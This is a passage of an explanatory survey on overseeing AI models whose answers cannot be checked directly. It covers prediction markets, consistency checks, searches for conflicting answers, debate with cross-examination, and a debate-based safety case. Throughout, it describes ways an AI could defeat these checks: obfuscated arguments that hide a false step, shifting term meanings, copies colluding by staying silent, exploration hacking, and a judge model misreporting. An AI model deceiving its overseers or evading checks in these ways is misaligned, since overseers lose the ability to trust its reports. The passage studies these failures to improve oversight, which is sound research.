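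The last answers were usually more accurate than the first. The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. The GPT models gained an average of 2.7 points on common misconceptions and 1 to 2 points on most other sets. On questions about justice, the GPT and Llama models got slightly worse on average. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 comparisons across all models and sets. One of the larger GPT models, gpt-oss-120b, lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues think that large models had less to gain because they started out more accurate, though the largest Qwen model still gained 13 points on one set.

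These results are weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. The researchers did not train the predictor and trader against each other, and there was no separate judge whose final opinion the predictor could predict. They compared a model's last answer with its first, so some of the gain could have come from giving it more chances to think. They also report up to 8% higher accuracy than debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point.

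Every question had two possible answers, and the researchers already knew which was correct. Gho and colleagues assumed that both roles would act in good faith and did not test a deceptive trader. They measured accuracy, so their results also do not show whether the arguments that changed the predictions were about the claims that were wrong.

### The missing second fact

Even a trader that makes a single argument can profit by leaving something out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a seller offers facts to a buyer forecasting an event. The buyer starts with a probability of 0.1. The first fact raises it to 0.4, and a second lowers it to 0.2.

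For the official, the event might be that the programme worked. The first fact could be that the trainees earned more after the course than before. The second could be that they enrolled after an unusually bad year, so their earnings would probably have recovered anyway.

If the buyer values information by how much it seems to improve her forecast, she will pay more for the first fact alone than for both facts together. Under a logarithmic score with natural logarithms, the first fact seems to be worth 0.31 and the two together only 0.04. The seller therefore reveals the first and withholds the second. The first fact is true, and the buyer reads it before deciding what it is worth, but she still overpays because she does not know what the seller left out.

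Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh build on an earlier system called the Information Bazaar. A buyer usually cannot judge information without seeing it, and once she has seen it, she no longer needs to buy it. In the bazaar, a language model inspects the information for her and decides whether to buy it. But the model could make the same mistake as the buyer in the example.

In the recursive version, that model can return to the market before it decides. It can request information about the first fact, and another seller can then offer the second fact. Another model can request information about the second fact in the same way, and the process can repeat up to a fixed depth.

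The models also have to pass on what they buy. In another of the paper's examples, a person is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the information that raw legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. While deciding which to buy, the person's model receives the information that boiling removes the toxins. If it does not pass this on, the person will eat rice, even though boiled legumes would have been better.

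Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that, before the sellers' offers are known, this method's expected result is at least as good as that of any other method that decides using only information the buyer has bought. The method can still lead to a bad decision. If no seller knows that the trainees had a bad year, or none offers to say so, asking more questions will not reveal it.

### Paying in hindsight

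The recursive market suits sellers who already have the information. A model in training has to use resources to produce its information, and for this case Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different scheme that generalises Hubinger's. Copies of the model add information one after another until no copy expects to gain by adding more. The evaluator then rewards each piece by how much it improved her decision, judged by everything she knows at the end.

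In the forecasting example, the first fact moved the buyer from 0.1 to 0.4. The second moves her to 0.2, and judged by that estimate, 0.4 was a slightly worse forecast than 0.1. The copy that revealed only the first fact loses about 0.05, and the copy that added the second gains about 0.09. A model that expects another copy to supply the missing fact therefore has no reason to leave it out itself.

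This scheme also removes the reward for releasing information in small pieces, because the payments add up to the improvement from the evaluator's first decision to her last, minus the cost of the information. If one coin moves her estimate the wrong way and the next moves it back, the loss on the first cancels the gain on the second.

In equilibrium, the first copy considers only information that no later copy can profitably add to and gives whatever looks most valuable, and the later copies add nothing. As with Hubinger's fully trained predictor, the official would then see no exchange that pointed to a disputed sub-claim, and would have to rely on the threat that a later copy would correct the first.

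That threat can also keep a copy from making a true claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a case in which one fact correctly supports a choice, a second seems to refute it, and a third shows that the refutation is wrong. The first two facts cost little to produce, but the third costs 100, and making the right choice is worth only 1 to the evaluator. The copy that could state the first fact expects another copy to refute it and nobody to produce the third fact in its defense, so it stays silent.

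The official's report could run into the same problem if the comparison group was sound. An objector could say, with almost no effort, that the trainees may have been keener to find work. Answering this might require a new survey of both groups. If the survey cost more than it was worth, the model would do better not to defend its comparison, and the procedure would lack completeness. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from such silence never exceeds some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but have not done so.

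### When nobody can check the answer

Both market making and payment in hindsight use the overseer's final opinion in place of the truth. If she will never find out whether the programme worked, a market can use its last forecast instead. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes such a market and gives the effects of government policies as one example of a question it could address.

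Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and gives a new probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market collects 20 forecasts on average. When it closes, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and each of the others receives a payment that depends on how much closer they brought the market to the final forecast.

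For example, a forecaster sees an encouraging placebo test and raises the probability that the programme worked from 44% to 60%. Under a natural-log scoring rule, the forecaster earns about 0.18 if the market closes at 80% and loses about 0.14 if it closes at 30%.

The final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because the person who made it had seen all the others and had additional information. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because they might otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. Earlier forecasters have less influence, since several people with their own information will forecast between them and the final forecaster. Forecasters who repeat the previous number earn nothing because they have not improved on it.

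Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that the forecasters are perfectly rational and share the same prior beliefs, and that, once the truth is fixed, knowing one forecaster's information would not help predict another's.

Copies of one AI model would violate this last assumption, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Even different models share many mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found with AI judges. If every forecaster wrongly believed that a general survey makes a fair comparison group, the final forecast would contain the same error, and the market would pay the other forecasters for moving towards it. The official could reduce the overlap by, for example, giving one forecaster the placebo test and another the records of how people enrolled. At least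 one forecaster would still have to recognise that the survey was a poor comparison.

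## Using contradictions in a model's answers to locate a false claim

An overseer who can't check any of a model's answers may still be able to show that one of them is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. It should also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage, since no team can win the tournament without doing so. If it instead gives 40%, at least one of the two answers is wrong, although nobody can tell which before the tournament.

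The official can question the model about its report in the same way. She asks each question in a separate session, so that the model can't adjust its answers to one another. Most tests use one of four rules:

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100% | The programme raised earnings: 80%. It did not: 35% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same claim get the same probability | The groups had similar earnings in 1975: 90%. In 1975 the groups earned about the same: 70% |
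| Ordering | A claim is at least as likely as any stronger claim | The programme raised earnings by over $500: 70%. It raised them at all: 60% |
| Conditional probability | P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | The groups were similar: 50%. The programme worked, if they were: 80%. Both: 60%, when it should be 40% |

### Measuring incoherence with bets

A careful bettor could make money from probabilities that break these rules. For example, in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked a model how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. It gave 40.00% for −1 to 0, 38.33% for 0 to 1, and 81.67% for −1 to 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to 78.33%.

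Suppose the model had to buy and sell tickets at these prices, and each ticket paid $100 if the return fell in its range. A bettor buys a ticket on each narrow range from the model, for $40.00 and $38.33, and sells the model a ticket on the wide range for $81.67, which leaves the bettor $3.34 ahead. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the bettor's tickets pays $100, which covers the $100 the bettor owes the model. If it falls outside, no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps the $3.34 either way.

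Probability theorists call a set of bets that wins whatever happens a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could contain them all. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked:

max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

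Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for claim *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on that claim, which is negative for a bet against it. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if claim *i* is true in outcome *j* and 0 if false. In the example, the three stakes total $300, so the profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The same number measures how incoherent the answers are, because at least one of the three probabilities would have to change by 1.1 percentage points or more to make them coherent.

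### What the checks have found

Fluri and colleagues first tried consistency checks on chess engines, which play far better than any person. Nobody can say what the right evaluation of a difficult position is, but rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change it. They tested the engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 such positions, which it scores from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but gave 0% after Black played the move the engine had recommended.

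These failures were rare, but a program that evolved positions to make the engine contradict itself found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of three to about seven.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events such as sports records and elections. They counted a violation as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, that means the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of the negation tests, 12.5% of the paraphrase tests and 16.0% of the ordering tests, but in 58.8% of the conditional probability tests. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four.

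In the legal experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers then slightly changed each suspect's criminal record. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but granted it when the suspect had a worse record. At least one decision in each of those pairs must be wrong, whatever one thinks about bail.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting tests to ten rules and eight models. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as incoherent as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks. Models that broke the rules more often tended to forecast less accurately. This correlation was strongest for conditional probabilities, at 0.69 to 0.92. For negation, it was slightly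 negative on questions drawn from news articles, so passing the negation check, the simplest of the ten, is weak evidence that a forecaster is accurate.

Newer models have improved on simple checks, though unevenly. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5's answers followed the negation rule almost perfectly. In the paper's own tests, the probabilities that the open model Qwen3.8-27B wrote out missed a total of 100% by an average of 12 percentage points. The average miss was 29 points when the researchers instead calculated the probabilities from the model's likelihood of answering "yes" or "no".

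Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The most coherent was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025. Betting against its answers would have guaranteed an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar, compared with 20 cents for the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2. Questions that linked two stocks or several days exposed more incoherence than questions about one stock on one day. But when the researchers put all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return to gpt-oss-120b in a single prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. An overseer who asks all her questions at once may therefore miss conflicts that separate sessions would expose.

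### From a conflict to a claim

If two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is false. A contradiction somewhere among a hundred answers is harder to trace, because most of them probably have nothing to do with it. The overseer needs to find a smallest conflicting set, which is a group of statements that can't all be true, but if any one is removed, the rest can be.

She can also add her own firm beliefs to the model's answers. The check then tests whether the model disagrees with her, as well as whether it disagrees with itself. Suppose it gives eight answers in separate sessions:

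1. The records contain no duplicates.
2. No earnings figures are missing.
3. The comparison group was a random sample of the working population.
4. Without the training, the two groups would have earned about the same.
5. The course lasted a year.
6. The averages are correct.
7. The programme admitted only people with very poor job prospects.
8. A placebo test found a large "effect" on earnings from before the training.

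These eight answers do not contradict each other. But the official firmly believes that, without help, people with very poor job prospects earn much less than the average worker. If that is right, the eight answers can't all be true.

QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, finds a smallest conflicting set by repeatedly dividing the statements in half. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains it with an example that runs nine tests on eight items. The official can follow the same steps in her search, keeping her belief in every test.

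| Answers tested with her belief | Result | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Compatible | The conflict needs something from 5 to 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Compatible | It needs 7 or 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Conflict | 7 is in the set, and she can drop 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | Conflict | She can drop 5 and 6 |
| 7 | Compatible | The conflict needs something from 1 to 4 |
| 1, 2, 7 | Compatible | It needs 3 or 4 |
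| 1, 2, 3, 7 | Compatible | 4 is in the set |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | Compatible | 3 is in the set |
| 3, 4, 7 | Conflict | She can drop 1 and 2 |

The search leaves answers 3, 4 and 7. If the trainees had very poor prospects and the comparison group was a random sample of workers, the two groups would not have earned the same without the training. She would have missed this contradiction if she had only compared the answers in pairs, because any two of the three are compatible with her belief.

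Finding a smallest conflicting set of *k* statements among *n* takes a number of tests proportional to *k* log *n*, so doubling the number of answers adds only a few tests when *k* is small. The method is less useful when the conflicting set is large. Suppose the model makes 99 claims that rank 100 groups, each that one group earned more than the next, and then claims that the last group earned more than the first. Removing any one of these 100 claims would resolve the contradiction, so the smallest conflicting set contains all of them.

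The search also needs a judge to decide whether each set of statements is compatible. Software can do this for statements in formal logic. For ordinary sentences, *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a language model. It combines this judge with QuickXplain and removes claims until the judge finds no more conflicts. This kept substantially more of the valid claims than asking the judge to sort the whole set at once. But models judge small sets more reliably than large ones, and the search starts with large sets. If the judge had wrongly found a conflict among answers 1 to 4, the official would never have looked at answer 7.

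### Which answers the model could withdraw

The official knows that three answers conflict with her belief, but not which one is false. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, studied the same problem in machines. His main example is a small circuit with five components that gives two wrong outputs. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would explain the outputs, with no component included unnecessarily. The circuit has three diagnoses, one consisting of a single component and two consisting of a pair.

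Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflicting set. A set is minimal if it no longer does this when any member is removed, so one diagnosis can have more members than another. In the official's case, a diagnosis is a set of answers that the model could withdraw to remove every conflict. If the only conflict is among answers 3, 4 and 7, the model could withdraw any one of the three.

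A second conflict narrows the choice. Suppose the official also believes that groups with very different earnings before the training would have continued to earn different amounts without it. Answer 8 reports a large difference before the training, so it conflicts with answer 4. The model now has three options:

- withdraw answer 4
- withdraw answers 3 and 8
- withdraw answers 7 and 8

She can't look up answer 4, because it is about what people would have earned in circumstances that never happened, but she can look up the placebo test. If the model reported the test correctly, answer 8 stands, and the only option left is to withdraw answer 4 as false.

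This reasoning depends on her beliefs being true. If she allows that they could also be false, then either answer 4 is false or at least two other statements are, and both of those could be her own beliefs. She can then ask the model about each belief. If the model rejects one and gives a reason, that belief may be the crux.

Reiter's method for listing diagnoses could miss some of them, an error that Russell Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected. If the method missed a diagnosis, the official would never consider that explanation.

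She could also show the model its conflicting answers and ask it to choose between them. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a model translates a problem into formal constraints, and a program looks for a smallest conflicting set among them. The model then sees only that set. It must either correct a constraint that misstates the problem or, if the problem really has no solution, leave them all unchanged. The prompt shows where the conflict is without revealing the right answer. An honest model might use this to correct a mistake in its report, but a model defending a false report would probably withdraw whichever answer it needed least.

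### Questioning an earlier copy

Some contradictions appear only when a model has to explain what it meant. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a dishonest argument from a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a full tub. The debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub overflows only if the total displacement increases. The debater could use either meaning, depending on which step the opponent attacked.

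To prevent this, the team let each debater cross-examine a copy of the other, taken from just after it made the statement in question. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it does not know which meaning will turn out to be convenient. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks it whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air:

- If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because the total displacement need not increase.
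- If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the premise, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If the copy changes its answer when asked again, the honest debater shows the judge both answers.
- If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can quote the refusal.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes. For the training report, a challenger could ask an early copy of the model whether "similar" includes earnings before the programme. If it does, the official can look up those earnings. If it doesn't, the groups' similarity gives her much less reason to accept the report.

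Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be far too long to read out in a debate. A debater that answers consistently has in effect committed itself to every detail of such a solution, and its opponent can ask about any of them. The argument requires each debater to know everything the other knows, so that the honest one can predict the copy's answers and ask about a detail that exposes the flaw.

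People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes. In one, each side has two members, and one of them leaves the room before the debate starts. If a debater seems to have changed the meaning of a term, their partner comes back, sees only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. The team had not tried this version. They thought cross-examination helped in practice but gave no figures, and they worried that a debater might succeed by being evasive. A language model is much easier to copy, because the overseer can restart it from the text of the conversation up to any earlier point.

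Some later studies had one language model question another. Fluri and colleagues mention concurrent work that used several rounds of cross-examination to bring out less clear-cut inconsistencies on questions with known answers. Hammond and Adam-Day rewarded their questioning verifier for reaching the right verdict, not for exposing a contradiction. Neither shows how well cross-examination works when nobody knows the answer.

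### False alarms and missed errors

An inconsistency does not always point to a false claim, because models often give slightly different answers to the same question, and two answers may conflict by chance. Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions several times and found that this randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in their paraphrase test. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, gpt-oss-120b gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, so averaging its answers helped little.

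The wording of a question can cause a more persistent inconsistency. Li, He and Li tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They gave it texts to which exactly one of three labels applied, and asked about each label separately. The three probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they came to 114%. If a model tends to say yes to whatever it is asked, its answers to the official may conflict even when the comparison group is good.

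Irrelevant remarks can have a similar effect. When Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to their questions, most of the notes increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The official should therefore keep her questions free of hints, repeat them, and ignore differences no larger than the model's usual variation. A search for the smallest conflicting set must also ignore these differences, or it will treat a difference of one percentage point as a contradiction.

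The opposite problem is harder to fix, because false answers can be consistent with each other. A forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would pass all of Andrews and Sarkar's tests. One who answered 50% to every question would pass seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, including the negation check.

The official's own beliefs help here only where they bear on the lie. To avoid the conflict among answers 3, 4 and 7, the model could say that the comparison group also had very poor job prospects. That would fit everything she believes, but she could disprove it from the survey's records. If the model instead falsely said that the trainees were no keener to find work than the comparison group, it might not contradict anything in the records or her beliefs.

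### Training against the checks

A developer might want to train a model to pass these checks, since they don't require known answers, but the model could become more coherent without becoming more truthful. Paleka and colleagues tested a related idea without any training. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, then adjusted the model's probabilities to remove the profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies between them. This made the forecasts more consistent under the rules the program used, but did not reliably improve consistency under other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

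Fluri and colleagues saw a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while its strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Training a model with a penalty for the profit a bettor could make removed most of its incoherence, and the model also answered factual questions more accurately than one trained without the penalty. But the training also rewarded the model for giving high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements. That reward alone cut the typical negation error from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the penalty cut it to 0.0015. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore have come from training on known answers, which the official does not have for her report.

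Paleka and colleagues suggest having an opponent look for the checks the model is most likely to fail. The official could also keep some of her questions and beliefs out of the model's training. The model might still learn from the rest what people like her tend to believe, and prepare a false account that fits those beliefs.

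## How a decomposition can hide the disputed claim

A challenger can tell that a report is wrong without being able to locate the mistake. Suppose the model estimates the earnings gain in a hundred steps, each a small adjustment for something like age, schooling or local wages, and a mistake in one step makes the estimate far too high. The challenger can tell that the estimate is too high because it has studied thousands of similar programmes, but neither it nor the model can tell which step is wrong. The challenger judges each step 99% likely to be right. If it has to choose one for the official to check, it will find the mistake in about one debate in a hundred.

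Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described this problem in December 2020. They call an argument obfuscated if it meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so long that no simple way of searching it is likely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

Narrowing the dispute by halves does not help, since the challenger would have to guess the right half every time. One of the team's own rules makes this worse by requiring debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim to examine. Barnes explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that an honest debater recovers these points on reaching the flaw, while a dishonest one who attacks a sound argument never does. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest challenger keeps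 losing points and almost never reaches the flaw.

An honest argument can look the same to the official. Suppose all hundred steps are right, but a dishonest challenger says that there is a mistake somewhere and that it can't find it. If the official starts at even odds that the argument is honest, then checks a random step and finds it sound, she should raise her estimate only to 50.3%. Fifty sound steps would raise it only to 67%.

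She therefore needs a policy for objections that don't point to a particular step. Under the earlier rules of Barnes and colleagues, an argument stood unless the challenger could show a flaw in it. Obfuscated arguments win under that policy, so the procedure is not sound. If she instead rejects every long argument that a challenger distrusts, honest proposers with long arguments lose, so the procedure is not complete. An honest proposer could avoid losing by convincing her that the challenger would have found any flaw. But this may be impossible to show her even if it's true, for instance if the proposer knows it only from having seen many similar arguments.

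### The physics debates

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate could fail when the best move was too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people could make debate fail this way using ordinary language. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they were studying.

One question was about a ball on a string attached to a pole. The dishonest debater defended a wrong answer with a tree of sub-questions, in which the answers at each level were supposed to imply the answer above them. At the early branches, the researchers couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every node. A reader of their post noticed that the honest debater had spread its doubt evenly over the parts, as someone would who knew only that the answer was wrong.

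The honest arguments were no easier to judge. The researchers partly expanded two of them, and each had around 30 nodes even with less than half the tree drawn. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

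They also looked for signs that would distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one. They considered whether the argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, but an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to build a different argument for a lay judge. They also considered length, but honest arguments can be long too, and an error in any one of many steps can ruin them.

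Their formal example shows how a proposer can spread an error so thinly. Suppose it must defend a false claim *F*. It picks a claim *A* that both debaters consider 50% likely, and offers two sub-claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. If *A* is false, it is the first. If *A* is true, it is the second, because *F* is false.

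The proposer can then split any sub-claim *X* into two parts using a new uncertain claim *Y*. One part is "if *Y*, then *X*", and the other is "if the first part is true, then *X* is true". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. So if *X* is true, both parts are true. If *X* is false, exactly one part is false, and which one depends on *Y*. Each round doubles the number of sub-claims but still leaves only one false. After seven rounds there are 128 sub-claims, and each is more than 99% likely to be true.

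Sub-claims like these would look odd in a report on job training. In the physics debates, the dishonest debater instead chose ordinary statements that an honest debater might make.

### A solvable problem with unsolvable parts

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a number-theory example in which both debaters can solve the main problem but neither can solve its parts. The problem is to decide whether a large number is prime. A computer can often show quickly that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. For example, if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

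A dishonest proposer might say that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 90. The first two of these nine claims are false, and anyone can check them. But suppose the number has several hundred digits and is the product of two secret primes, and the proposer divides the range into a thousand intervals. At most two of the thousand claims are false. The challenger knows that the number is not prime, but finding an interval that contains a factor is far beyond its ability. The proposer can't find one either, but it can make the claims without knowing which are false.

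Barnes and Christiano had used a similar example, and they doubted that it would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof that the test works, that is good evidence that there is none, whereas failing to find a factor is hardly evidence that none exists. They worried more about subjects where the honest debater has no such explanation.

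The 2024 article generalizes the example into a model. In it, the debaters can predict human judgement and have also learned heuristics that answer some questions people can't judge directly. Each use of a heuristic replaces a longer calculation that a person could judge. Suppose an argument takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps small enough for a person to judge. Writing out the whole argument would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, the proposer writes the first 1,000, the challenger picks one, and the proposer expands only that one, for a total of 2,000.

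The work is reduced only if the challenger knows which step to pick. If the heuristics return "don't know" for all 1,000 steps, the proposer can fill in its own answers, one of them wrong. The challenger must then expand every step to find the wrong answer, which brings the total back to a million. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the same imbalance, in which the proposer can build such a decomposition efficiently but neither side can efficiently locate the flaw.

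The challenger could respond with a test of its own. It multiplies two primes that only it knows and asks a fresh copy of the proposer whether the product has a factor in a given interval. If the copy gives a wrong answer, the challenger can prove it. A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". That would count against the proposer only if the test was about as hard as the original problem, and the researchers replied that they did not know how to state this condition usefully. For some problems, making up a test with a known answer is also too hard.

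### A model that delegates to its own copies

Obfuscation can also affect methods without debate. In iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, a model splits a task into parts and gives them to copies of itself, which may split them further. To recommend a holiday destination, for example, it might have one copy look up flights and another compare climates. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole team and repeat the process.

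Suppose such a model has to decide whether a very large number is prime, and it asks each of a thousand copies to look for a factor in a different interval. Each copy searches for a while, finds nothing and reports that there is probably no factor there. At least 998 of the reports are right, but the model combines them and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. No copy lied, and nobody chose the decomposition to deceive.

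According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer, and an overseer can't always tell it from a good decomposition without unpacking the whole tree.

### Four other places to hide a crux

An obfuscated argument hides a false step among many true ones. A short decomposition can also hide the disputed claim, and this may be the greater danger in a report with only four sub-claims.

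| What hides the crux | How it could happen in the training report | How the challenger could respond |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous term | "Earnings" means the average among people with jobs in one sub-claim, and the average among everyone in another | Ask the model what it meant |
| An omitted consideration | The report does not mention that the follow-up survey missed a third of the trainees | Point it out, if the challenger knows about it |
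| A false aggregation rule | The report treats any three of the four sub-claims as enough, so a poor comparison group does no harm | Dispute the rule |
| A leaf the official misjudges | A test found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and she takes this to mean that they were alike | Explain the mistake and hope that she accepts the explanation |

A model can do any of these without intending to deceive. It can use a word loosely, overlook the missing trainees, or weigh up evidence when the claim is true only if every part is true. It can also learn to write leaves that officials misjudge without planning to, since training rewards whatever the judges accept.

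An ambiguous term is harder to deal with when the ambiguity is deliberate, because the proposer can change the term's meaning to suit the attack, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can expose the change, but Buhl and colleagues warn that some newer forms of debate, including prover-estimator debate, do not penalize a proposer for using a term inconsistently.

Omissions and false rules are hard to challenge when the challenger may attack only one sub-claim, because every sub-claim may be true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which debater's answer the sub-claims best support. For the training report, the challenger could concede all four sub-claims and dispute this question instead. It could argue that the trainees the survey missed may have done worst, in which case the average for the rest makes the programme look better than it was. But the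 challenger has to know about the missing trainees to make this objection. If the records don't show how many people the survey missed, an honest challenger may never think of it.

A leaf that the official misjudges is harder to answer, because her verdict ends the debate. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training. Systematic mistakes remain a problem because a proposer can win with the same kind of false leaf every time. Researchers can look for such mistakes by testing judges on questions with known answers, though the results may not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. They consider getting reliable human judgements one of the hardest parts of the approach.

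### When both debaters stay silent

So far the challenger has tried to expose the error, but in many proposals the two debaters are copies of one model. If that model aims to get the programme renewed whether or not it worked, the copy playing the challenger may detect the poor comparison group and not mention it. The copies do not need to communicate, because each can infer the other's goal. The official would see a debate about missing earnings records, or no objection at all, and could not tell whether the copies were hiding a problem with the comparison group or honestly agreed that there was none.

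A challenger that loses because it stayed silent about the comparison group earns less reward, so training should normally remove the silence. If the challenger raises the comparison group even once and wins, training makes it more likely to do so again. But training can reinforce only arguments the model produces. A model can keep training from rewarding an argument by consistently avoiding it, which researchers call exploration hacking.

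Buhl and colleagues deal with this possibility in a safety case sketch. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. They would train the agent through debate and then argue for four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game well.
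2. Models that play it well give correct answers most of the time.
3. The rate of errors will not grow much once the agent is at work, because the training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

If both debaters held back good counterarguments, they would not be playing as well as they could, which would undermine the first claim. The sketch therefore requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not missing large rewards by leaving strategies untried. For example, they suggest training the challenger further against a fixed proposer and checking whether the challenger starts winning more often. They hope such evidence will be easier to define and obtain than proof that a model has no hidden aims, but they say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

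The second claim is threatened by obfuscated arguments, terms that shift in meaning, leaves that people misjudge, and a dishonest judge. Human judgements are expensive, so the judge would be a model trained to imitate them, and it might misreport what people would say in order to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues think this risk is manageable because the judge need not be more capable than a person. A developer could test whether it is able to scheme.

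They do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. The fourth claim also limits the sketch to cases where no small number of bad decisions can do serious harm. That may be a reasonable assumption for an official who renews one programme and can reverse the decision next year.

### How common the problem is

The official can mostly ignore obfuscated arguments if they are possible only in a few unusual areas of mathematics. A reader of the 2024 article suggested something close to this. An obfuscated argument works only if it spreads the chance of error over many leaves. That is easy with prime factors but may be difficult in many other subjects, and people may be able to identify those subjects in advance. The reader also suspected that an elaborate lie would soon contradict itself.

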